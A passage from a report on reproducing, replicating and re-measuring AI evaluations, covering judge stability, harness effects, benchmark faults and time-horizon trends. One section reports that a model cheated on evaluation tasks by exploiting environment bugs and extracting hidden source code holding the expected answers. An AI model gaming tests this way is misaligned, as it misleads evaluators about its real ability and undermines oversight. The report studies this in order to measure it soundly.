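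In the first campaign, a judge model estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct, and the team ranked the solutions by these estimates. The team then repeated a tenth of the requests in the same session. It required a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the original and repeated rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median over 31 groups of solutions was 0.40.

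The probability estimates were stable, with a median change of only 0.7 percentage points, but the rankings were not. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so the model gave them nearly equal probabilities. In the typical group of four, the smallest gap between solutions ranked next to each other was about three ten-billionths, so a tiny shift could reverse their order.

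In the second campaign, a judge model ranked ten solutions in a single answer. The team sent 100 requests, then sent the same 100 again at least 24 hours later. The full ranking was the same in 78 cases, short of the required 99. In half of the other 22, the only change was that two adjacent solutions swapped places. The top-ranked solution was the same in 95 cases, and about 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. A team that chose its measure after seeing the data could therefore have called the judge either unstable or almost perfectly stable.

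Zhu and Zhang repeated the 100 requests five times on each of two days to test their first suspicion, that the provider had changed something overnight. The median agreement was 80.5% between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between sessions on different days, so the delay made no measurable difference. On four providers' services, median same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

They also ran an open-weight judge on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. When the server handled one request at a time, 1.3% of the repeated rankings differed. With eight other streams of requests in the background, 10.8% differed. Heavy load can therefore produce as much instability as the commercial services show, even with kernels meant to prevent it. But they tested only one model on one server under one pattern of load, and the result does not prove that load causes the commercial services' instability.

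These figures apply to judge models that rank nearly equal solutions to artificial arithmetic problems. An ordinary accuracy score should be more stable because it averages over many questions, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel. If 10 of 200 answers switched between right and wrong at random, the score would typically move by only about 1.6 percentage points. Zhu and Zhang concede that their two thresholds were unrealistic. They set them without first measuring how consistent such a judge could be, and they estimate that a pilot of about a thousand requests would have shown that neither threshold could be met.

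From these results they derive three levels of snapshot identity and propose that every evaluation report its level.

| Level | What identifies the snapshot | What a team can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Model name only | The visible behaviour during a single period of testing |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment ID that the provider has pinned | The weights are fixed, but the behaviour is still not identical byte for byte |
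| L2 | A hash of self-hosted weights, batch-invariant deterministic kernels, a pinned hardware class and a pinned framework version | Repeats are far more stable than on shared services while the server is quiet, but the team must verify exact repetition |

Most outside evaluators of a closed model can reach L1 at best. Some providers add a "system fingerprint" to each answer, a code for the server's configuration, but it did not help Zhu and Zhang predict stability. DeepSeek returned the same detailed fingerprint throughout, yet 12% of the repeated rankings differed. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day. Answers agreed 85% of the time when their OpenAI fingerprints matched and 88% of the time when they didn't.

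### Repeating published studies

When Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published work, missing material stopped them more often than random variation did. They examined 85 papers with language-model experiments from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Thirty-five papers had no code or data, and another 15 had material that was incomplete beyond repair. Of the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with complete artefacts. The team could run only five of these. It partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

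The team ran each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and accepted an original figure if it fell within the central 95% of the new results. The largest gap was in a study of translation between programming languages. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but none of the 15 new runs exceeded 56%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. A different version of GPT-4 might, because the paper did not specify which version it had used and the team had to pick one.

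The same problem affects most of the other attempts. Two papers gave no version of GPT-3.5. A third named the June 2023 version, but its published code did not, and the team ran a later one. Under this report's definitions, a run on a later snapshot is a re-measurement. Only a run on the old snapshot would show whether the change of model explains a mismatch, but providers withdraw old models, and at least four of the 18 studies depended on a model that was no longer available. The failure to reproduce any of the five studies in full is therefore better evidence of how researchers document and preserve their work than of whether the original results were true.

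Matching a published result can also be weak evidence if scores vary widely between runs. In a study on finding security flaws in code, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 identical runs. The published value of 75.2% fell within that range, but almost any plausible value would have.

ACM's badges were little help in telling good artefacts from bad ones. The strongest badge in the sample certifies that others can reuse a paper's artefacts, but half of the papers with this badge did not meet its requirements a year after the award, and may never have met them.

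### The same model at several sites

The international network's joint exercises avoid some of these problems because the teams can talk to each other and compare files. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. The network published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

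The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the discrepancy to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and in how long an answer could be. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%, while Britain's stayed at 94.8%. Singapore and the United States had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt, but Britain had used different ones, which may explain the remaining gap.

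On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving its instructions and measured 82.7 out of 100. The British team used basic instructions and measured 73.3. The Singaporean team used basic instructions with four examples and measured 77.5. None of these is a failed reproduction, because the teams had not tried to use the same harness. Each score can be right for its own prompt, but a reader who sees only one would not know how much the prompt contributed to it.

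The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In the third, described by Seah and colleagues, the British, Australian and EU teams first agreed on a common baseline for the hacking tests: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then changed one setting at a time so it could attribute any change in the results to that setting.

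In the test by Baek and colleagues, Singapore and Korea shared the tasks, agents, grading criteria and judge, but each built its own software. On Singapore's six tasks, Model B was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore (58.3%) and 21 of 60 in Korea (35.0%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in a hundred comparisons. The gap is somewhat less surprising because it was the largest of six in the study, which covered three agents on two sets of tasks. The other five gaps were all under 5 percentage points.

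Nearly all of the difference came from how well Model B did the work, since it handled the data safely in all 60 runs in Singapore and in 59 of 60 in Korea. The software differed in several ways that could matter for correctness. In Korea, the agent had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore the two took turns in a conversation. The institutes also set different limits on run length and connected the agent to different versions of some tools. Because so much of the harness was new, the test is closer to a replication than to a strict reproduction. It indicates how far an agent's score can depend on software that a short summary of the results would not mention.

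### Choosing a tolerance

For the 200-item example in the previous section, chance could explain a gap of up to 4.4 points between two single runs. But a smaller gap does not show that the results agree, because the test may be too small to detect a difference.

Suppose a model solves 27 of 30 problems (90%) in the original test and 24 (80%) in the repeat. By the simple formula, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points. The 10-point gap is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a true difference of 20 points. The formula slightly overstates the noise when both teams use the same problems, but the conclusion is the same. Treating "no significant difference" as agreement would make very small tests the most likely to confirm a result.

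In an equivalence test, the team must show that the two results agree. It first chooses a tolerance, the largest difference it considers unimportant. It then computes a confidence interval for the difference between the results and declares agreement only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as using a 90% interval that extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the measured difference. Zhu and Zhang recommend this rule, with a tolerance based on a pilot.

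On GSM8K, the corrected American score was 96.4 ± 0.5 and the corrected British score was 94.8 ± 0.6. If the margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, the difference is 1.6 points with a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.8. The 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 2.9 points, so the scores agree within a tolerance of 3 points but not 2. The interval also excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant, though it may still be too small to matter.

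The right tolerance depends on how people will use the score. A repeat that could be off by 5 points does not support a published comparison that rests on a 4-point lead, but it may be precise enough if the claim is only that a model scores far above chance.

A stricter tolerance requires more runs. If two teams measure the same underlying score, they have about a 90% chance of demonstrating agreement when the tolerance is at least 3.3 times the standard error of the difference. For single runs of the 200-item test, that is about 7.4 points. To have the same chance of showing agreement within 3 points, each team would need about six runs. The teams should choose the tolerance and number of runs before the repeat, because it is easy to find a tolerance that fits the results afterwards.

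### A faulty test reproduces its fault

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a fault that an exact rerun could not have revealed. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a problem that users reported in a public software project. A model proposes a change to the code, and the scorer runs tests to see whether it works. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), human reviewers checked this selection of tasks so that it would measure models' ability more reliably than the original SWE-bench.

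In February 2026 OpenAI published the results of its audit in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 82 of them (59.4%), the tests rejected solutions that worked.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, even if the other 362 are flawless. A model that solved every problem in a sensible way could lose up to 16 points for reasons unrelated to its skill. If a second laboratory ran the same model on the same tasks, it would deduct about the same points, so even a very close match between the two scores would not show whether the tasks were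 faulty.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, those it could validate on its own computers. A model that scores 80% on these would score between about 77% and 81% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 16. Anyone comparing Epoch AI's figures with a developer's has to allow for this before looking for other causes of a gap.

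Faults in judge models and test environments also persist when a test is rerun. In the third joint exercise, two judge models' grades for agent safety differed from those of human graders in roughly 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages the judge models' grades were too lenient. A second team using the same judge would probably get grades that were too lenient as well. In the hacking tests, the models ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed.

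### Drummond's objection

In the 2009 paper that swapped the meanings of the two terms, Drummond argued that exact repetition is not worth having. In his view, a second experiment is informative because it differs from the first. If a result survives a change of data or method, it evidently did not depend on the details that changed, and an exact repetition cannot show this. SWE-bench Verified supports his argument, since any number of exact reruns would have left the 82 faulty tasks in place.

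The GSM8K case, however, shows that exact repetition is useful for finding errors because few things can explain a difference. The model and the questions were the same, so the teams only had to examine the code, the prompts and the settings to find the real cause. If the Singaporean team had measured 89.9% on its own mathematics problems, while the American team measured 96.4% on GSM8K, everyone could reasonably have concluded that the new problems were harder. A rerun can also show that a developer published its luckiest result, or that the written instructions do not produce the reported score. A test with new questions might miss both problems, because a difference in difficulty could hide them.

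Drummond is right about the limits of a successful repetition. It supports the claim that this harness gives this score for this snapshot, but adds very little to the claim that the model is good at mathematics or repairing software. But he underrates repetition as preparation for other checks. A team that cannot get the original score under the original conditions does not know what a different score under new conditions means.

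Repeating a test is also often cheap. Most of the studies that Angermeir and colleagues repeated cost $30 to $40 for all 30 runs, although the translation study cost about $30 per run. When a test is cheap, it makes sense to do at least one full rerun before anything else. Long agent tasks can cost far more, so a team can recompute the score from the logs, rerun a random sample of the tasks, and save most of its budget for new ones.

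## Replication: testing the same claim by other methods

A replication uses new items or methods, so it can show whether the result depended on the original questions and prompts. Researchers disagree about what must stay the same for the second study to test the same claim.

### Two accounts of replication

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which every possible outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim. They call the common definition, a repeat of the original procedure, "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". Under their definition, a consistent result has to raise confidence in the claim and an inconsistent one has to lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Many studies that test an old question by a new method meet only the first condition. Researchers count a success as support but blame a failure on the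 new method. Nosek and Errington call such studies generalizability tests.

The philosopher Machery gives a narrower account in *What Is a Replication?* (2020), based on which components of an experiment the researchers treat as random factors. A factor is random if its cases are treated as a sample from a larger set, and fixed if the researchers are interested only in those particular cases. A replication draws new cases for the random factors, and its only purpose is to assess the experiment's reliability, roughly whether it would give the same result again. Machery thinks the idea of a "conceptual replication", which tests an old hypothesis by a different method, is confused.

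Suppose the claim is that GLM-5.2 can answer graduate-level science questions without help, and the evidence is its score on GPQA Diamond. The two accounts would classify some possible follow-up studies as follows.

| Change | Nosek and Errington | Machery |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Replication, because a low score would count against the claim | Replication, because the old questions stood for a larger set |
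| New wording of the prompt | Replication if the claim covers any reasonable prompt | Replication if the original team treated its prompt as one of many |
| Web search | Not a replication, because a high score would not support a claim about unaided answers | Not a replication, because the absence of tools was fixed |
| Scientists question the model in conversation and grade its answers | Replication if researchers agree that poor answers would count against the claim | Not a replication, because the method of testing was fixed |

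The accounts disagree about whether the conversation study can count as a replication. Nosek and Errington hold that a replication can use a different method. They even see this as a sign of maturity, because researchers must understand a claim well to know in advance that a different test should give the same answer. When a claim is poorly understood, they consider copying the old procedure a sensible substitute. Machery holds that the conversation study may be valuable but does not assess the reliability of the multiple-choice test.

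Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replication and regards Machery's proposal as a misleading change of vocabulary. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that Machery allows too few generalizations from a replication because he misunderstands how generalization relates to random sampling. Their objection matters for AI tests because the standard error of generalized accuracy treats benchmark questions as a random sample of all possible questions, although people write and select them rather than drawing them at random.

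Nosek and Errington's account is the better guide to whether a study bears on a claim, since governments care more about what a model can do than about one test of it. Machery's distinction is most useful when an evaluator writes the claim, because specifying which prompts, tools and questions it covers also specifies which changes a second team may make. Under both accounts, an exact rerun would also count as a replication, whereas the adapted scheme classifies it as a reproduction.

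Successes and failures also carry different weight when testing claims about capability. If a developer says that a model can solve a type of problem when users prompt it well, a second team that fails with a careless prompt has learned little about the claim. By Nosek and Errington's test, this attempt is not a replication, because the team would have counted success as support but should not count failure as disproof. If the claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous, one success by any legitimate method refutes it. Another failure adds support only if the team tried hard enough that a capable model would have succeeded.

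### Re-analysis of the same runs

The easiest way to change the method is to analyse the saved outputs differently. Nosek and Errington call this a test of robustness and distinguish it from replication because it uses no new data. Reanalysis can still change a result more than a new experiment would.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI agents, published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol based on the same set of runs. METR measures a "time horizon". It records how long skilled people take on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its chance of success:

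p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by METR's definition. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted these attempts:

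- as failures, METR's standard rule: about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours;
- as successes: more than 270 hours;
- left out: 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% (four out of six) if the analyst drops the attempts that involved cheating. The first rule suggests a 50% horizon below 16 hours, and the other two suggest one above it.

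The three rules also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules, but it may understate skill, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the scorer. Dropping the attempts assumes the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, and in this case it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

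Both higher estimates fall outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours because that interval covers only chance variation under one scoring rule. A reader who saw only the standard estimate would miss most of the uncertainty. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concludes, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks.

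*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) applied re-analysis to a whole study. The original study asked eight language models to read a prompt and list its parts, such as rules and conditions. Sarkar repeated identical requests and measured how far the lists overlapped by dividing the number of parts two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, and Sarkar ranked them by consistency. Sarkar then examined seven claims and assumptions. Only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained strongly supported.

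Sarkar tested the ranking with a bootstrap. A computer drew a new, same-sized set of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again, 10,000 times over. The bottom model stayed last in 99% of usable draws, but the top two each kept their place in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The apparent winner had completed the test on only three prompts, and the runner-up on 22. The ranking was therefore good evidence of which model was worst, but not of which was best.

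Other conclusions depended on rules that seemed too minor to report. Sarkar had measured some combinations of model and prompt more than once and had to choose which results to use. Preferring the runs with a larger time budget gave identical lists in 35 of 127 combinations (27.6%), while preferring the earliest runs gave 26 (20.5%). Switching to the second rule changed the results for four of the eight models. Sarkar's first comparison of the rules had found a change in only one model because it replaced one row of the table instead of applying each rule throughout, so it understated how much the results depended on the choice.

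The study used an unusual task and few prompts, and Sarkar chose which claims to examine, so the finding that one claim in seven survived does not show how often published evaluations would fail a similar audit. But Sarkar could find most of the problems in the saved files, without running the models again.

### The same model in two harnesses

The next step is to run the snapshot again with a different harness. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple games that are new to the model and come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and goals by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

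The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which provides the same basic interface for every company's models. Under this harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. These features keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense a long history so that earlier work remains available, which is called compaction.

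The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at all six levels, so readers can separate the effect of the harness from the effect of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
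| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness made a large difference to scores at every level of reasoning effort. Effort had a large effect in the Standard harness, although the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort. It had almost no effect in the Provider Adapter harness, perhaps because scores there were already near the maximum. A team that tested only one harness would have reached a different conclusion about the value of more reasoning.

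The 62.7% score is evidence of how Astra compares with other models under equal, minimal conditions, while the 99.9% score is evidence of what it can do with the memory features its developer built for it. It would be wrong to conclude from the lower score that Astra could not master the remaining games, because the higher score is direct evidence that it could. However, the higher score is not evidence that Astra could master them with only its own notes. Neither score is enough to support a claim about all unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

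Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's own earlier coverage, which had made this comparison. In the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. That is an improvement of about 55 points, rather than the 92 points implied by the mixed comparison.

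OpenAI had drawn attention to the harness two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes its investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

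OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and in selling access to the software interface it recommends for such tests. ARC Prize has no such interest, and its results for Astra support OpenAI's broader claim that these features help its models on ARC-AGI-3. Those results extend the claim to another model, but replicating it for GPT-5.6 Sol would require testing Sol itself.

### How fast task lengths are doubling

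A trend claim describes change across a series of models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Several later estimates suggest faster growth, and people often cite them together as if each were an independent confirmation. The table sorts these estimates by what they changed. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year.

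| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Relation to the original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original paper | 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 3.3× | The original claim |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | Same tasks, later period |
| METR, revised tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | Partial replication |
| UK AISI's fit to METR's data | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× | Re-analysis |
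| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× | Generalization |
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | Generalization |
| UK AISI, own hacking tasks | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× | Generalization |
| UK AISI, own hacking tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× | Generalization |

METR's original paper already contains some re-analysis. When a set of very short software tasks was excluded, the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. The 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, was about a fifth of the 50% horizon but followed a similar trend. This is expected from the formula above, which gives an 80% horizon of h × 0.25^(1/b). If b is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of h and doubles at the same rate.

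UK AISI's fit to METR's data adds little independent evidence. UK AISI used the 80% horizon and a recent period, but METR had chosen the tasks, timed the people and run the models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes the 4.2-month figure to METR, so a reader who finds it under both names might count one set of measurements twice. Outsiders can do such re-analyses because METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

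METR's comparison of its old and revised tasks is closer to a replication. In January 2026, METR (2026) fitted the trend since 2023 on each set of tasks, using mostly the same models, and got doubling times of 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the revised ones. Both showed growth, but the gap is large for a forecast. Over two years, the old tasks imply growth by a factor of about 21 and the revised tasks by about 48. The replication is only partial because the same organisation used the same method. A constant doubling time also fitted the revised-task results slightly less well.

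The hacking studies test whether the trend extends beyond general software work. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity tasks with the help of ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. UK AISI used its own set of narrow hacking tasks and also measured the 80% horizon, CyberScoop reports. If METR's claim covers only its kind of software task, a slower trend in hacking would not count against it, so the hacking studies are generalizability tests by Nosek and Errington's test. They would be replications if the claim were that AI agents are improving at this rate on all technical tasks.

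UK AISI's estimate fell from 8 to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and that it was unclear whether they marked a new trend. The two models completed nearly all of the longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the tests can't measure the task length at which they would start to fail.

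Estimates for recent models are also the most sensitive to scoring rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate was at least 24 times as high when cheating counted as success as when it counted as failure. That difference is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. The scoring rule used for one model at the end of a short series could therefore noticeably change the fitted trend.

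In all of these estimates, the length of the software and hacking tasks that leading models can complete doubles in less than a year. Excluding UK AISI's earlier estimate, the doubling times for periods starting in 2023 or later range from 4.2 to 5.7 months, but the studies used different tasks, periods and success thresholds. To tell whether hacking skills are growing more slowly than other software skills, we would need results from the same models over the same period.

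### What a failed replication can mean

When a replication fails, Nosek and Errington see three possibilities: the original result was a false positive, the replication is a false negative, or the claim holds only under conditions that nobody had recognised. Their example of a hidden condition is Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which indicated that nerves transmit signals chemically. Other researchers, and Loewi himself, could not repeat the result. The failed attempts had used summer frogs, and it later emerged that their hearts respond to the chemical differently from those of winter frogs.

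For AI models, hidden conditions often concern how the evaluator draws out the model's best performance. The second team may have used a weaker prompt or a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. Its test items may also require a different ability, such as remembering obscure facts instead of reasoning about science. The difference between the two results may also be due to chance, or the original claim may be false, for example because the model had memorized the answers.

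A team that changes both the items and the prompt cannot tell these explanations apart. It can learn more by testing the same snapshot on the old and new items, using both the old and new prompts with each set. Suppose the original score was 80% and the new score was 60%. The table shows four invented patterns of results for the four tests.

| Old items, old prompt | Old items, new prompt | New items, old prompt | New items, new prompt | Likely explanation |
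|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61% | 79% | 60% | The new prompt is weaker |
| 80% | 79% | 61% | 60% | The new items are harder, test something else, or were not memorized |
| 80% | 61% | 62% | 60% | The result depended on one combination of items and prompt |
| 62% | 61% | 61% | 60% | The original score does not reproduce |

To check whether the new items in the second pattern are harder, the team can test both sets on older models whose training ended before anyone published the original questions. If those models also do 20 points worse on the new items, the new items are probably harder. If they score the same on both sets, memorization becomes a more likely explanation for the newer model's drop. Subject experts can then judge whether both sets test the same ability.

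Chance is easier to check. In the earlier example with 200 items, two single runs on different samples of items could differ by 9 points by chance, so chance could explain a gap of 7, but a gap of 20 would need another explanation.

The team also needs a positive control, a case where the test should succeed. Sarkar's audit shows what can happen without one. The original study had called the models of DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) inaccessible because requests to them failed. Most likely, Sarkar's software timed out after 60 seconds, too soon for models that reason at length before answering. In a later trial with 11 models, Sarkar set a tight limit on output length. Eight gave unusable answers, but all eight gave valid ones when allowed longer outputs. The trial does not prove what went wrong originally, since the original test had no such limit and the original models were no longer available.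 Sarkar withdrew the claim that the models were inaccessible.

A developer can blame almost any failure on weak prompting, so that explanation needs its own test. OpenAI tested it for GPT-5.6 Sol by naming the two settings and measuring the score with them. But companies have more reason to look for faults behind a low score than a high one, and correcting only low scores would bias published results upwards. To avoid this, teams can agree beforehand how much effort each side may put into prompts and which results would count against the claim. Nosek and Errington warn that researchers who decide afterwards whether a study was a replication can dismiss the failures and keep the successes.

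No replication design can prove that an original result was a false positive, because the result might still appear under some untried condition. But each failure to replicate under conditions that should not have mattered narrows the claim. If a model solves graduate-level questions only with one prompt and one set of items, the claim that it "can do graduate-level science" is no longer useful, even if the original score was honestly reported.

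### Why agreement can mislead

Successful replications can also mislead, because tests that share a fault can agree with each other. The National Academies illustrate this with an archer whose arrows land close together but far from the bull's-eye. If nobody can see the bull's-eye, the tight cluster may look like accuracy.

A second test adds more evidence when its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of two tests supports a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. After one supportive result, the odds that the claim is true are 0.9 to 0.2, a probability of 82%. If the tests err independently, a second supportive result raises the probability to 95%, from odds of 0.9² to 0.2². Now suppose that every false success comes from a flaw the tests share, such as leaked questions that appear in both, so that whenever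 the first test supports a false claim, the second does too. The odds after two supportive results are then 0.9² to 0.2, a probability of about 80%, which is no better than after the first test alone.

The errors of two tests usually overlap only in part, and evaluators seldom know by how much, but they can at least list what the tests have in common. A second test can repeat the first one's error if it reuses a judge model that is too lenient, even with new questions, or if it reuses questions that the tested model has memorized, even with a new judge. Sarkar found that a more consistent model can also be less correct when nothing is leaked. Mistral-large-3 gave slightly more consistent lists than the smaller Ministral-3, with averages of 0.80 and 0.77, but it found only 84% of the parts marked in the prompts, compared with 94% for the smaller model.

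METR, Lyptus Research and UK AISI all measure a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it. If that time is a poor guide to what is difficult for a model, all three doubling estimates could be wrong in similar ways. METR's original paper reports that models do much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks, so agreement among tests with neatly defined tasks is weak evidence about jobs where people have to work out what to do as they go. A study that tracked models' performance on real projects, with people judging whether the work was usable, would be subject to different errors, so finding a similar trend there would add more support than another fit to the same kind of data.

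## Re-measurement: measuring again after the model has changed

Reproduction and replication both need the original model snapshot. Once a company has replaced it, a new test measures a different model, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the earlier claim. Even a matching score can mislead. Suppose a faulty scorer gave a model 70% when its true score was 60%, and an update then raised the true score to 70%. A careful test of the updated model would give 70% and appear to confirm the original figure, even though that figure was wrong.

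Testing the new version once is enough to find out what it can do now, but measuring the change requires results for both versions from the same harness.

### The change formula and the bridging run

Let S(M, H) be the score of model snapshot M on harness H. The change from an old snapshot to a new one is

change = S(new, H) − S(old, H).

Evaluators often revise their tests between two model versions, so the published scores are S(old, H) and S(new, H′), where H′ is the revised harness. The difference between them has two parts:

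S(new, H′) − S(old, H) = [S(new, H′) − S(old, H′)] + [S(old, H′) − S(old, H)].

The first bracket is the change in score due to the model, and the second is the effect of revising the harness on the old snapshot's score. Both contain S(old, H′), the old snapshot's score on the revised harness, which comes from a bridging run.

METR published the figures for such a comparison when it revised its software tasks in January 2026. It measured the 50% time horizon of two GPT-4 snapshots, dated March and November 2023, on both the original and the revised tasks.

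| Snapshot | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

GPT-4's horizon grew by 57% between the two snapshots on the original tasks and by 3% on the revised tasks. Someone who compared the March snapshot's original figure with the November snapshot's revised figure would report a fall of a third, from 5.4 to 3.6 minutes, although neither set of tasks shows a fall. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the March snapshot on the revised tasks runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes), but this comparison would be just as misleading if they were exact. The table also shows that the size of a change depends on the harness, so reports should name the harness as well as the two snapshots.

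Evaluators have to do bridging runs while the old snapshot is still available. METR tested the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew the models, and had to use its old software to do so. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools, and others had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend.

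If the old snapshot is no longer available, evaluators can still compare it with the new one in some cases. When they have kept the old harness working, they can run the new snapshot on it to measure the change directly. When only the scoring has changed, they can apply the new scorer to the old snapshot's saved answers. When only some items have changed, they can compare the two snapshots on the others. METR, for example, removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and updated 53. An old model's saved results on the 102 unchanged tasks are still usable if the surrounding software has little effect on scores.

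A weaker substitute is to run other models that are still available on both harnesses and assume that the withdrawn model's score would have shifted by a similar amount. But METR's revision lowered the November 2023 GPT-4's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so no single conversion factor would have worked. If none of these options is available, the new score is a fresh evaluation and cannot support a claim about change.

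### GPT-4 in 2023: changed answers or lost ability?

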